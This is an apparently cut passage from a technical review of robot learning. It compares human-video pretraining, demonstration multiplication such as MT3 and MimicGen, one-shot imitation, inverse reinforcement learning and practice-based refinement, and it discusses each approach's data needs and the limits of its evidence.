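The *EgoScale* team tested its policies on five tasks that require skilled fingers, such as separating one card from a deck and moving liquid with a syringe. Fine-tuning used 100 robot demonstrations for each task, or 20 for rolling up a shirt. As human pretraining data increased from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, the average share of each task that the robot completed rose from 30% to 71%. The error in predicting human hand movements also fell steadily with the amount of data $D$:

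$$L = 0.024 - 0.003\,\ln D$$

The fit is almost perfect ($R^2 = 0.9983$), but it uses only five data points. Zheng and colleagues define $D$ as the number of hours, which would make the error negative beyond about 3,000 hours, so $D$ presumably counts thousands of hours. Even then, the predicted error reaches zero at roughly 3 million hours, so the improvement has to slow down before that.

To connect human movements to the robot, they also recorded people and the robot doing 344 similar tabletop tasks with matching cameras. They collected about 50 hours of data from people wearing gloves and trackers, and 4 hours from teleoperating the robot. With this extra training, the robot learned to fold a shirt from a single robot demonstration, succeeding in 88% of attempts. It succeeded in 55% of attempts at unscrewing bottle caps. Policies failed when trained without the large-scale pretraining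 or without the matched recordings.

Besides the one demonstration, the team supplied 100 human demonstrations of folding the shirt and 100 for each of the three bottles, recorded to match the robot's view. People still had to demonstrate the new task many times, but they could do nearly all of those demonstrations with their own hands.

In *HumanScale*, Ma, Bi and colleagues pretrained one copy of a network on 5,000 hours of human video and another on 5,000 hours of robot recordings. They fine-tuned both on 100 robot demonstrations of each of 15 tasks, then measured their error in predicting robot actions. The two copies had nearly equal error on those tasks. On 25 other tasks, the copy pretrained on human video had about 20% lower error, and adding more robot data brought no consistent improvement.

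The team kept the robot pretraining tasks separate from the test tasks, but everyday human video may well include similar chores. The abstract also lists gains of 52.5 and 90 points in success on a real robot as if they came from this comparison, but the baseline in those tests was a network with neither kind of pretraining.

*Open-HumanWAM*, by some of the same researchers, repeated the comparison using success rates instead of prediction errors. On RoboTwin, 1,000 hours of human video gave better results than 5,000 hours of robot data. With only 100 hours of each, robot data did slightly better in unfamiliar scenes. *HumanNet* (2026) used a different type of network and found that 1,000 hours of human video worked only about as well as 100 hours of robot data. An hour of human video may therefore replace anything from six minutes to more than five hours of robot data, depending on the network,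 the processing and the test.

Human video seems to help robots mainly with unfamiliar conditions. Ma, Li and colleagues' stronger network, given 50 demonstrations per task, succeeded about 88% of the time in familiar RoboTwin scenes, with or without human video. With new backgrounds, success was 29% without human video, 49% with 100 hours and 73% with 50,000 hours, so the first 100 hours helped nearly as much as the other 49,900.

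Pretraining on human video also reduced the number of robot demonstrations needed. In tests with an earlier version of the network, a policy pretrained on 5,000 hours of human video did better against new backgrounds with five demonstrations per task than an unpretrained one did with 50. In familiar scenes with ten demonstrations, pretraining raised success from 35% to 50%, so ten demonstrations were still too few for reliable work.

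On a real robot, pretraining on all 50,000 hours raised average success on four tasks from 57.5% to 87.5%. With a different tablecloth or lighting, average success rose from 2.5% to 67.5%. Each task had 50 robot demonstrations and ten attempts per condition.

The company results are more impressive but harder to check. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025) describes a model pretrained on 270,000 hours of recordings. More pretraining improved its success on real robots, even with only 5.6 hours of task data. The best results, up to 99% in some cases, still needed more than 550 hours of task data.

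GEN-1 followed in April 2026, with over half a million hours of recordings from people wearing low-cost devices and no robot data in pretraining. Generalist reports an average success rate of 99% with about one hour of robot data per task. GEN-0 averaged 64%, and a version without pretraining 19%. These averages match the results for three tasks:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
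| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

Generalist chose the tasks and ran the tests, and acknowledges that GEN-1 doesn't reach 99% on every task the company has tried. GEN-1 also uses reinforcement learning and other forms of human guidance, so its gain over GEN-0 doesn't come from human recordings alone. An hour of robot data is about six times what ALOHA used for each task, so GEN-1's main improvement over ALOHA is in reliability, not in the amount of robot data.

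Dyna Robotics (2026) pretrained its Dyna-2 model on more than a million hours of first-person human video. The company highlights a manufacturing task on which success rose from 20% to between 80 and 90% as pretraining data increased. It also says that the model can learn new tasks with a few hours of fine-tuning, and that 13 minutes of data were enough to teach a pair of robot hands to twist open a bottle cap.

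*A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* reports a combined score on 14 tasks of 20% with 1,000 hours of video, 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million. Each tenfold increase added 11 points on average. At that rate, a score of 90% would take more than 2 billion hours, although four data points are too few to support such a long extrapolation. Individual tasks can also improve suddenly. The score for turning a key in a lockbox stayed at 0% up to 100,000 hours and reached 90% at a million.

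Dyna Robotics designed, ran and scored these tests, and has not released the model or its data. Another 39 tests, done before any robot training, include 27 tasks from a public dataset, so outsiders could repeat part of that experiment on their own models.

### Has scale solved the correspondence problem?

All of these projects still needed robot data to learn a new task well.

| System | Human recordings | Robot data for each new task | Who chose the robot tasks |
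|---|---|---|---|
| EgoScale | 20,854 hours | Usually 100 demonstrations | The research team, led by NVIDIA |
| Open-HumanWAM | 50,000 hours | 50 demonstrations | The university-led team, plus a public benchmark |
| GEN-1 | Over 500,000 hours | About 1 hour | The company |
| Dyna-2 | Over 1 million hours | A few hours or less | The company |

Robots can sometimes do a task without demonstrations of it on their own bodies, as when $\pi_{0.7}$ folded shirts with an unfamiliar pair of arms, but success is usually lower. Ma, Li and colleagues trained a version of their model on both human and robot data and gave it pictures of the desired result. Without demonstrations of the tasks, it succeeded in 30.5% of attempts across 20 real-world tasks, compared with 20% for the same model trained without the human data.

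Scale has therefore reduced the correspondence problem but not removed it. From human recordings, a network can learn what objects look like in many settings and roughly how hands move them. It still needs robot data to learn how a particular robot's motors, joints and cameras behave. Much of the remaining cost has shifted from paying operators to running software that estimates hand positions, converts them and discards bad footage. Most of this work can run automatically, but at the prices mentioned earlier, a million hours of prepared footage would cost 600 to 800 million yuan.

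Every new type of robot adds time for matched recordings. When Zheng and colleagues switched to a robot with three-fingered hands, they got the best results by adding recordings from that robot to the matched data. Suppose each new body needs 54 hours of matched recordings, as their first robot did, and that someone else has already done the large-scale pretraining. If this reduces the time per task from 6.7 hours to 2, as in the earlier illustration, the matched recordings save more time than they take once the robot has learned 12 tasks. They would add little to the time needed to teach one robot 1,000 tasks, but a team that wants a new robot to do only five would spend less time teaching each task from scratch.

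## How far can a few demonstrations be stretched?

Besides adding human video, another way to reduce the need for robot demonstrations is to supply knowledge that a cloned policy would otherwise have to learn from many examples. In *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, Dreczkowski and colleagues at Imperial College London taught a robot arm 1,000 tasks with one demonstration each. Recording took 17 hours, or about a minute per task. In the earlier illustration, recording 200 demonstrations of each task would take 6,700 hours.

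### Retrieve, align and replay

A method called Multi-Task Trajectory Transfer (MT3) divides each task into two phases. During *alignment*, the gripper moves to the right place relative to the object, and the route doesn't matter. During *interaction*, it manipulates the object, which requires an exact movement. For example, a robot can bring a plug to a socket by many routes but has to push it in along one line.

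The teacher starts recording only when the gripper is in position, so the demonstration covers just the interaction. The computer stores the gripper's path, an image that includes distances, and a short description such as "open bottle". When a user asks for a task, the system works as follows:

1. It finds all the stored demonstrations of the skill named in the request.
2. It picks the one whose object best matches the object on the table in shape and orientation.
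3. It estimates how far the object has moved and turned since the demonstration.
4. It moves the gripper's starting position by the same amount, and a motion planner takes the gripper there.
5. The robot repeats the recorded movement without looking again.

Let $G$ be the gripper's pose (its position and orientation) at the start of the interaction, and $M$ the estimated change in the object's pose. Then:

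$$G_{\text{new}} = M\, G_{\text{demo}}$$

If a mug has moved 20 cm to the left, the gripper starts 20 cm further left. If the mug has also turned by 30 degrees, the gripper's starting position rotates 30 degrees around the mug.

The software for recognising objects and estimating poses needs training beforehand, but a new task needs only a new recording. This avoids retraining a shared policy, which could make the robot worse at old tasks. The replay in step 5 is like one very long action chunk. The robot can't make an error worse by reacting to it wrongly, but it can't correct the error either.

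### More demonstrations or more objects?

Dreczkowski and colleagues compared MT3 with ordinary cloning, in which one network learns the whole task, and with three methods that kept MT3's two phases but used cloned policies for one or both. The team generated 1,000 simulated approach paths for every demonstration to help the cloned policies learn to approach objects.

The first experiment covered four skills, including scooping and insertion, and varied the number of demonstrations from 1 to 50 for each of 12 tasks. MT3 given three demonstrations per task did better than every other method given 50, both on these tasks and on eight more with new objects. Two cloned policies, one for each phase, also did better than a single one, so dividing the task helped by itself. With fewer than ten demonstrations per task, the two-phase methods were about ten times as data-efficient as ordinary behavioural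 cloning.

The two-phase methods levelled off near 50 demonstrations, while ordinary cloning improved fastest between 10 and 50. The team expects cloning to overtake them eventually, but it had not done so when the experiment stopped. Each success rate is based on only 36 attempts at the taught tasks or 24 at the new ones.

The second experiment spread 150 demonstrations over 10, 30 or 50 tasks. As the number of objects grew, MT3 got better at handling new ones, because its store was more likely to contain a close match, but it got worse at the tasks it had been taught. For example, if the store holds three demonstrations with each of five mugs, it may have none that shows the right mug at the right angle. MT3 then has to use one with either a different mug or a different angle.

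Ordinary cloning improved on both taught and new tasks. With 150 demonstrations spread over 50 tasks, it did about as well as with 600 demonstrations of the 12 tasks in the first experiment. The skills differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests why cloning should outperform MT3 when data are plentiful. A network trained by cloning can learn from what all the demonstrations have in common, whereas MT3 follows only one. If a new jug needs a tilt halfway between two recorded tilts, MT3 will use one of the two.

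The cloned policies in this study did not start from a large pretrained model, so the results don't show whether MT3 would beat a model such as $\pi_{0.7}$ when both have only a few demonstrations.

### The thousand-task test

The 1,000 tasks involved 402 objects and 534 narrower skills, such as placing a mug on a coaster. The team tested each of these tasks, and 100 tasks with new objects, twice, making 2,200 attempts in all. The scene contained 5 to 20 other objects, and the lighting varied. The robot succeeded in 78% of attempts at the taught tasks and 68% at the new ones.

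Two attempts per task are too few to show which individual tasks are reliable. At Cowling's pace of 50 seconds per attempt, even that much testing would take 31 hours, nearly twice as long as recording the demonstrations.

Success rates were above 80% for wiping, stirring, placing and grasping, where small errors in position rarely matter. Plugs and small keys were harder because they need millimetre precision. The pose estimator relies mainly on an object's overall shape, so it could fail to detect a kettle's spout and send the gripper to the wrong side. Putting a book into a backpack often failed because the book has to lift the flap, and a camera can't show how stiff the flap is.

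An evaluator examined the failures on taught tasks. The published shares add up to about 95%.

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Wrong estimate of the object's pose | 23.9% |
| Unsuitable demonstration retrieved | 22.3% |
| Object not separated correctly from the scene | 19.5% |
| Other causes, mostly a held object sitting differently in the gripper | 29% |

About two-thirds of the failures therefore began before the interaction, so better vision software could prevent many of them without any new demonstrations.

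The test was easier than ordinary housework in some ways. The team turned objects by at most 45 degrees from their orientation in the demonstration, the same range it had used to train the pose estimator. Each task was also a single interaction. If failures are independent, a job with two interactions would succeed about 61% of the time, and a job with ten about 9%.

### Multiplying demonstrations in simulation

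The same geometry can also produce training data for ordinary cloning. Mandlekar, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *MimicGen*, used it to turn about 200 human demonstrations into more than 50,000, nearly all in simulation:

1. A person records a few demonstrations, usually ten per task.
2. The computer cuts each recording into pieces that involve one object each, such as grasping a mug and then placing it in a drawer.
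3. It puts the objects in new positions and transforms each piece to match.
4. The simulated robot carries out the pieces in order, moving in a straight line from the end of one to the start of the next.
5. The computer keeps the new recording if the task succeeds and discards it otherwise.

With $E$ as the gripper's recorded pose, $O$ as the object's recorded pose and $O'$ as its new one, the new gripper pose is:

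$$E' = O'\,O^{-1}E$$

The term $O^{-1}E$, the gripper's pose relative to the object, stays the same. MT3 does this kind of calculation whenever the robot acts, so it has to estimate the object's pose from camera images. MimicGen does it before training, when the simulator provides every pose. The cloned policy then works from images and can react during the movement.

Training policies on 1,000 generated demonstrations instead of the original ten raised their success rate from 11% to 91% on robomimic's nut task and from 1% to 82% on a three-part assembly. In most of the tasks compared, 200 generated demonstrations were about as useful as 200 human ones. Increasing the number of generated demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 helped a lot, but going from 1,000 to 5,000 made little difference.

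Generated demonstrations can train a useful policy even when most attempts to generate them fail. In one version of a gear-assembly task, 8% of attempts succeeded, yet a policy trained on the successes completed the task in 76% of its rollouts. However, more than 850 of the 1,000 successes came from three of the ten human demonstrations, so a large generated dataset can contain little variety.

MimicGen worked less well on real robots. Policies trained on generated data succeeded in 36% of attempts at stacking blocks and 14% at loading a coffee machine, though policies trained on only the ten original demonstrations never succeeded. Mandlekar and colleagues suspect that the straight connecting movements, which they had lengthened for safety, lowered the success rates. The camera images contained little information about when to make these movements.

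MimicGen assumes rigid objects and needs a known sequence of steps, the object's pose at the start of each step and an automatic check for success. *MESA* (2026), a set of tests for robot policies, used it with 1,125 human demonstrations of 80 tasks. *MESA* first tried five demonstrations per task and dropped tasks for which fewer than 10% of generation attempts worked. Generated datasets may therefore favour tasks that suit the method.

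### Later ways to generate demonstrations

A rope or towel has no single pose that describes its shape, so *SoftMimicGen* (Moghani, Azizian and colleagues, 2026) calculates a smooth distortion that maps the object's recorded shape onto its new one, then bends the gripper's path in the same way. Starting from one demonstration of bending a rope into a U, it generated 49 successes in 50 attempts, compared with four for MimicGen.

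They also tested policies on real robots, using 1,000 simulated demonstrations generated from a single human one for each task.

| Task | 30 real demonstrations | 1,000 generated | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel | 77% | 70% | 77% |
| Shape a rope | 47% | 33% | 77% |
| Load a bag | 33% | 63% | 93% |

Generated data alone did worse than 30 real demonstrations on two of the three tasks. Combining the two worked best for the rope and the bag, so the simulation did not replace real recordings.

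*OneDemo* (Qian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) replaced MimicGen's fixed rules with trial and error in simulation. A language model suggests which object each step involves. The computer then learns when each piece of the demonstration should end and how to adjust its path, with task success as the only reward. Across nine two-armed tasks, 98.4% of the edited demonstrations succeeded. Cloned policies trained on 1,000 of them per task succeeded 99.6% of the time, compared with 76.3% for policies trained on the same amount of data from DexMimicGen, a two-armed version of MimicGen.

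All these tests were in simulation, with objects of fixed shape, and the team chose source demonstrations that replayed reliably. The edited movement also doesn't react to anything that happens during a piece. When the team used it to control a simulated robot directly, the robot succeeded in only 57% of its attempts to pull an object with a stick, a task that benefits from constant correction.

Generated data can also reproduce flaws in the human demonstrations. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoDemo*, started with 20 human demonstrations for each of four tasks and used several methods to generate 3,000 more. Policies trained on transformed or slightly altered versions of the human movements could take a needless detour around a banana before grasping it. The team's own method used trial and error in simulation to find several ways to succeed. Policies trained on its data succeeded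 in 78% of attempts on a real robot, compared with 39% for the best alternative.

For some tasks, software can plan the movements without human demonstrations. In *DemoStream* (2026), a planner generated successful demonstrations in over 90% of attempts, compared with 35% for MimicGen. Policies trained on the planner's data succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 34% for those trained on MimicGen's data. But someone has to describe the task in a form the planner can use. The review *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) warns that generated data can spread errors in geometry, physics and labels, and calls for comparisons that start from equal numbers of human demonstrations.

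### Giving the robot an example as it acts

In *one-shot imitation*, a robot attempts a new task after a single demonstration. One way to do this is *in-context imitation*, which adds the demonstration to the policy's input instead of training on it. With $D$ as the demonstration, the policy becomes:

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid o, D)$$

The numbers $\theta$ stay fixed, as they do when a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt.

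Researchers usually train a policy specifically to learn tasks from a few demonstrations. They might give it one demonstration of a task and have it predict the actions in another demonstration of the same task, then repeat this for many tasks. *Contact Trajectory Prompting* (2026) describes two approaches. ICRT treats observations and actions as a sequence and predicts what comes next, while Instant Policy uses a form of diffusion.

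A single demonstration can be ambiguous. If a teacher moves a cup to the left, next to a plate, the goal could be to put it on the left side of the table or beside the plate. *ICLR* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of methods that predict actions directly from the demonstration. A general-purpose language model may not benefit from a demonstration at all. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) cites research in which one demonstration brought no overall gain when such a model controlled the robot directly.

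The broadest recent result comes from Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026. After one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, the company's model succeeded in 59% of attempts on average across ten short tasks like opening jars and taking money out of a wallet. After ten training steps on about 50 demonstrations per task (five minutes of recordings), the average rose to 83%.

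Generalist AI had not trained the model specifically to learn from examples in its input. People could record an example with hand-held grippers, and in some cases the robot could copy what someone did with their bare hands in front of its cameras. When the team supplied separate demonstrations of unzipping a pouch and taking money out of it, the robot did both in sequence and generated the movements in between.

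This approach doesn't yet suit long tasks, because the demonstration and the robot's recent observations have to share 30 seconds of memory. The model also relies on more than eight months of pretraining, and Generalist AI compares adapting it to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows". The company doesn't report a success rate without a demonstration, so it is unclear how much of the 59% is due to the demonstration.

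### Working out what the teacher wanted

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that explains the teacher's behaviour, then finds a policy that earns it. Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026), in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, write the problem essentially as:

$$\max_r \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{teacher}}[r] - \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]\Big)$$

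Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average reward. The computer alternates between adjusting the reward $r$ so that the teacher scores higher than the learner and adjusting the policy $\pi$ so that the learner catches up.

Gammelli and colleagues point out that many rewards can fit the same demonstrations. A driver who takes the motorway might want to save time or avoid junctions. A reward of zero for everything also fits, because it makes every behaviour equally good. The method therefore needs further assumptions about which rewards are plausible.

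The adversarial form, GAIL, comes from *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), by Ho and Ermon. A second network, the *discriminator*, examines pairs of situations and actions and estimates the probability $D$ that each came from the teacher. The learner then practises, with this reward:

$$r = -\log(1-D)$$

If the discriminator gives an action a 10% chance of being the teacher's, the learner's reward is about 0.1. At 90%, the reward is about 2.3. As the learner improves, the discriminator has to rely on subtler differences. If it can no longer detect any, the learner is reaching the same situations and taking the same actions as the teacher, about equally often. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, a 2018 survey, doesn't fully count GAIL as inverse reinforcement learning, because GAIL never recovers the teacher's actual reward.

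GAIL can learn from fewer demonstrations because the learner practises recovering from its own mistakes. If it drifts to the edge of a lane, where the teacher never drove, it earns little reward, so it learns to steer back without being shown how.

*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) gives conditions under which adversarial imitation learning should need fewer demonstrations than cloning. Cloning has to identify the teacher's policy from demonstrations alone. An adversarial learner can learn how the environment responds through practice, so it needs demonstrations mainly to narrow down the reward. If there are few plausible rewards, it needs fewer demonstrations. Without practice, Simchowitz and colleagues' exponential lower bound still applies.

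The amount of practice has been the main obstacle. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) tried to reduce it, but Han and colleagues note that later methods could still require thousands of attempts. Their method, MPAIL2, learns to predict the results of its actions and uses these predictions to plan. It learns from what the robot observed during the demonstrations, without the teacher's actions or a programmed reward. The table compares it with a diffusion policy trained by cloning, which was given the teacher's actions.

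| Real-robot task | Cloning | MPAIL2, best saved version | MPAIL2, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | 94% | 100% | 62% |
| Pick and place | 12% | 82% | 68% |
| Put a mug on a plate | 34% | 55% | 35% |

Learning to pick and place took under 40 minutes, including the time to reset the scene. The team tested several versions and chose the best, so the last column is closer to what a user would get without such tests. In that column, MPAIL2 was far better on one task, about equal on another and worse on the third.

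### What each method needs instead

All these methods save demonstrations by requiring something else.

| Method | Demonstrations per task | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| MT3 | One or a few | The robot can locate the object, and a recorded movement will work without correction |
| MimicGen and its successors | About 1 to 20 | A realistic simulation, a way to check success and, usually, a known order of steps |
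| In-context imitation, as in GEN-1.5 | One, lasting a few seconds | Very large-scale pretraining and a short task |
| Inverse reinforcement learning and GAIL | Potentially fewer than cloning | The robot can practise safely, and the teacher is good at the task |

Meeting these requirements also takes time. In the earlier illustration, recording 200 demonstrations takes 6.7 hours and recording ten takes 20 minutes. MimicGen would therefore save work only if building the simulation, defining the steps and writing the success check took less than about 6.3 hours per task. This is easier when 50 tasks share one simulated kitchen than when each task needs its own scene. With inverse reinforcement learning, 40 minutes of practice per task would add up to about 670 hours for 1,000 tasks, and someone might have to put the objects back after every attempt.

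## Can practice replace demonstrations?

With reinforcement learning, a robot learns by practice and in principle needs no demonstrations. But someone still has to define a reward, prevent damage and reset the scene after each attempt. Practice also takes more computation than copying demonstrations, because the robot has to find good actions by itself.

Most robotics teams combine the two methods. Suppose a person records $d_0$ demonstrations that take $t$ hours each, and the robot then makes $n$ practice attempts that each take up $m$ hours of the person's time. With $s$ hours for setting up the reward and the practice area, the human time per task is:

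$$d_0 t + n m + s$$

In the earlier illustration, a task without practice takes 200 demonstrations, or 6.7 hours. Suppose 100 demonstrations and 200 practice attempts are enough instead, which is about what *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used. If a person watches and resets every attempt at Cowling's pace of 50 seconds, the total is 6.1 hours, a saving of only 0.6 hours. If the robot can reset the scene and a program can judge the result, only the 3.3 hours of demonstrations remain. Both totals leave out $s$, which could easily cancel the saving on a task that needs special equipment.

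### Go with and without human games

The best-known case of practice replacing human examples comes from the board game Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. DeepMind had first used behavioural cloning, training a network to predict the moves in about 30 million positions from human games. The program then improved by playing against itself.

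AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, used no human games. It began with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. DeepMind also trained a network of the same type on human games. This network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but played worse.

AlphaGo Zero still learned partly by copying the moves chosen by its own search. Before each move, the program used its network to guide a search through many possible continuations. The search usually found a better move than the network's first suggestion, so training adjusted the network to predict the search's choice, along with the eventual winner. The improved network then made later searches stronger.

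Go is unusually well suited to learning by practice. The rules specify exactly what each move does, so a computer needs no separate simulation of the world. The winner is always clear, losing does no harm, and a new game starts instantly. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games at about 19 a second. A robot that made one attempt every 50 seconds would need nearly eight years of continuous work to make that many.

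### Cloning first, practice afterwards

Robots usually start practising from a cloned policy because they can't learn from a reward until they receive some of it. If random movements succeeded once in 10,000 attempts, a robot making one attempt every 50 seconds would wait 139 hours on average for its first success. At the same pace, a cloned policy that succeeds 20% of the time would succeed about every four minutes. Practice can then help the robot succeed more often and finish the task faster.

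Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in $\pi^{\ast}_{0.6}$, describe how Physical Intelligence does this with a large vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Their method, Recap, begins with a model pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, which they fine-tune on demonstrations of the new task. They then repeat three steps:

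1. The robot attempts the task. A label records whether each attempt succeeded, and a person may take over to correct mistakes.
2. A second network, the *value function*, learns to estimate how far the robot is from finishing.
3. The computer uses these estimates to mark each action as good or bad, then trains the policy on all the data with the marks as an extra input.

The marks depend on the action's *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse things went than expected. Suppose the value function estimates that 400 steps remain. The robot works for 50 steps, and the new estimate is 300. It has made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50, so the advantage is +50. If the robot instead drops the object during those 50 steps and the new estimate is 420, the advantage is −70.

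As with $\pi_{0.7}$'s quality labels, the engineers set the extra input to "good" when the robot is working. By the rules of probability, an ideal policy trained this way would choose an action $a$ in situation $o$ with probability:

$$\pi(a \mid o, \text{good}) = \frac{\pi(a \mid o)\;P(\text{good} \mid o, a)}{P(\text{good} \mid o)}$$

For example, suppose the robot grasps a cup slowly in 70% of the recordings and quickly in 30%. If 10% of the slow grasps and 60% of the quick ones are marked "good", the new policy will use the quick grasp 72% of the time. The policy can shift towards better actions already in the data, but the formula gives no probability to an action nobody has tried. The robot's own variation and the human corrections therefore matter because they can add new actions to the data.

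On some of the hardest tasks, Recap more than doubled throughput (successful completions per hour) and roughly halved the failure rate. Halving the failure rate would double throughput by itself only if the robot had initially failed in at least two-thirds of its attempts, so on any task where it started out more reliable, it must also have become faster. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. It also assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging.

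Recap reduced the amount of correcting people had to do, but they still gave the initial demonstrations, judged the attempts and sometimes took control of the robot. One policy's practice can also help train another. For example, $\pi_{0.7}$ learned from the attempts of specialist policies that had practised.

### Practising the last millimetre

In March 2026 Physical Intelligence announced a quicker method for movements that need great precision. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested it on four real-robot tasks: installing a screw, fastening a zip tie, plugging in a charger and plugging in an Ethernet cable. Some of these tasks allow less than a millimetre of error.

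Retraining a model with billions of parameters after every few attempts would be slow, so Xu and colleagues leave the large model unchanged during practice. Before practice, they adapt it with a small set of demonstrations. They also train an added network to compress the large model's internal signals into a short list of numbers, called the "RL token". Another network has to reconstruct the original signals from this list, so the list must keep most of the useful information.

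Two small networks then learn during practice. One, the *critic*, estimates how much reward a proposed movement will eventually bring. The other, the *actor*, adjusts the movement that the large model suggests. With $x$ as the current situation, $\tilde{a}$ as the suggested movement and $Q$ as the critic's estimate, the actor looks for a movement $a$ that maximises, in simplified form:

$$Q(x,a) - \beta\,\lVert a-\tilde{a}\rVert^2$$

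The second term penalises large departures from the suggestion, so the robot makes small corrections to a movement that is nearly right. A larger $\beta$ keeps the robot closer to what it learned from people.

The reward is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise, but it shrinks with each step the robot takes. If it shrinks by 1% per step, a success after 50 steps is worth 0.61 and a success after 100 steps is worth 0.37. Working faster therefore increases the reward even if the robot already succeeds every time.

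Within a few hours of practice, a robot's success rate at a difficult screw insertion rose from 20% to 65%. It still failed about one attempt in three, which is too often for a production line. The robot also became up to three times as fast, though only at the hardest part of a task. On some tasks, it was faster on its own than when people steered it.

A supervisor still had to mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and could take over when needed. At Cowling's pace, the supervisor would judge about 216 attempts in three hours of practice. This is easier than steering a robot, but it still requires a person to be present.

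### A program that judges progress

Zhai and colleagues tried to hand the scoring to a model as well. They trained it to compare two images of a task and estimate how much closer to completion the second one is. It learned from more than 4,000 hours of recordings of people and robots, without needing anyone to score them. In a recording of $T$ frames, the correct answer for moving from frame $i$ to a frame $\Delta t$ later is:

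$$c = \frac{\Delta t}{T-i}$$

In a recording of 100 frames, going from frame 20 to frame 60 therefore counts as completing half of the remaining task. Playing the frames in reverse gives examples of negative progress. The formula assumes that a demonstration always moves towards the goal, so the team set progress to zero where almost nothing changed between the images. It would still give the wrong value for a useful detour, such as backing away to try again.

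The model could often estimate progress for tasks and robots that were not in its training data. On Google's RT-1 recordings, its estimates had a correlation of 0.71 with the true order of the frames, and 0.91 when it was given one recording of the task as a reference. A demonstration can therefore be useful even when the robot doesn't copy its actions, because it shows what progress looks like.

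When this model provided the reward, average success on four real-robot tasks rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts. Each success rate was measured over ten trials, so a task measured at 90% could have a true rate from about 55% to nearly 100%.

The robot still depended on people. The team recorded nearly 100 demonstrations before practice began, because the policy had to be good enough to succeed sometimes. If the robot went too long without a success during training, the policy quickly got worse and almost never recovered. People helped by recording extra demonstrations of situations where the policy struggled, putting the robot and objects back into those situations so that it could practise them, and demonstrating the solution if it still couldn't find one. With this help, the robot learned about 50% more efficiently, and success reached 100% in the best case.

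### Robots that choose what to practise

In these projects, people chose the task, whereas Nguyen and Oudeyer studied a robot that chooses its own goals and uses demonstrations only as occasional guidance. They call their family of algorithms SGIM, for socially guided intrinsic motivation. "Intrinsic motivation" here means that the robot, without an outside reward, picks goals on which its performance is changing quickly.

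Nguyen and Oudeyer (2018), in *Socially Guided Intrinsic Motivation for Robot Learning of Motor Skills*, explain the first version, SGIM-D, using the simulated fishing robot from their test of different teachers. A cast is described by 25 numbers, four for each of the arm's six joints and one for the duration. The robot has to learn which numbers put the float at any chosen point on the water. It works as follows:

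1. The computer divides the water into regions and keeps track of how well the robot has done in each.
2. It usually picks a target in a region where performance is changing quickly, and sometimes one at random.
3. If earlier casts have landed near the target, the robot tries to improve on them. Otherwise it is more likely to try random movements.
4. After every 30 casts, the robot briefly imitates a teacher's cast and adds the place where that cast landed to its possible goals.
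5. When a region has collected enough targets, the computer splits it in two, separating areas of fast and slow progress.

A score $\gamma$ runs from −1 for a complete miss to 0 for a perfect hit. Taking the last $\zeta$ targets in a region, the algorithm compares the older half with the newer half:

$$\text{interest} = \frac{\left|\sum_{\text{older}}\gamma-\sum_{\text{newer}}\gamma\right|}{\zeta}$$

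If the average score over ten targets has risen from −0.6 in the older half to −0.4 in the newer half, the region's interest is 0.1. Interest is zero if every cast scores −1 because the targets are out of reach, or if the robot already hits every target. Choosing the targets with the largest errors would waste practice on impossible ones.

The robot also learns from its misses, because it stores every movement with its result. If a cast lands in the wrong place, the robot can use that movement later to reach that place.

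Nguyen and Oudeyer compared five ways of learning over 5,000 casts. Watching demonstrations without practising gave the largest errors, even larger than trying random movements. The robot had few examples to learn from and could not reproduce the teacher's movements exactly. Two methods had similar errors, considerably smaller than those of random movement: practising self-chosen goals without a teacher, and spending all 30 casts between demonstrations imitating the latest one. SGIM-D did best, with about half the error of random movement, and approached the limit set by random variation in the simulation.

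Demonstrations were especially useful when the robot didn't know which goals were possible. In another test, the robot chose targets from an area 10,000 times larger than the one it could reach. Without a teacher, it scattered its goals across the whole area and learned less well. With SGIM-D, it kept its goals close to the reachable part, because the demonstrations had shown where that was.

SGIM-D receives demonstrations on a fixed schedule, whether or not they are useful. In *Active Choice of Teachers, Learning Strategies and Goals* (2018), Nguyen and Oudeyer let the robot decide when to request a demonstration and from which teacher. Their algorithm, SGIM-ACTS, can practise alone, copy a teacher's movement, or try to achieve the teacher's result with its own movement. Like Duminy and colleagues' robot, it weighs its recent progress with each choice against a cost, which is 1 for practising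 alone and 2 for asking a teacher.

Researchers tested SGIM-ACTS on a simulated one-jointed arm that had to throw a ball to different distances and heights, or place it at different angles. One teacher was good at throwing and two at placing, but the researchers made the robot misread part of one placing teacher's movements to create a correspondence problem. Over 8,000 attempts, SGIM-ACTS had lower average error than random movement, practice alone, or any fixed way of learning from a single teacher.

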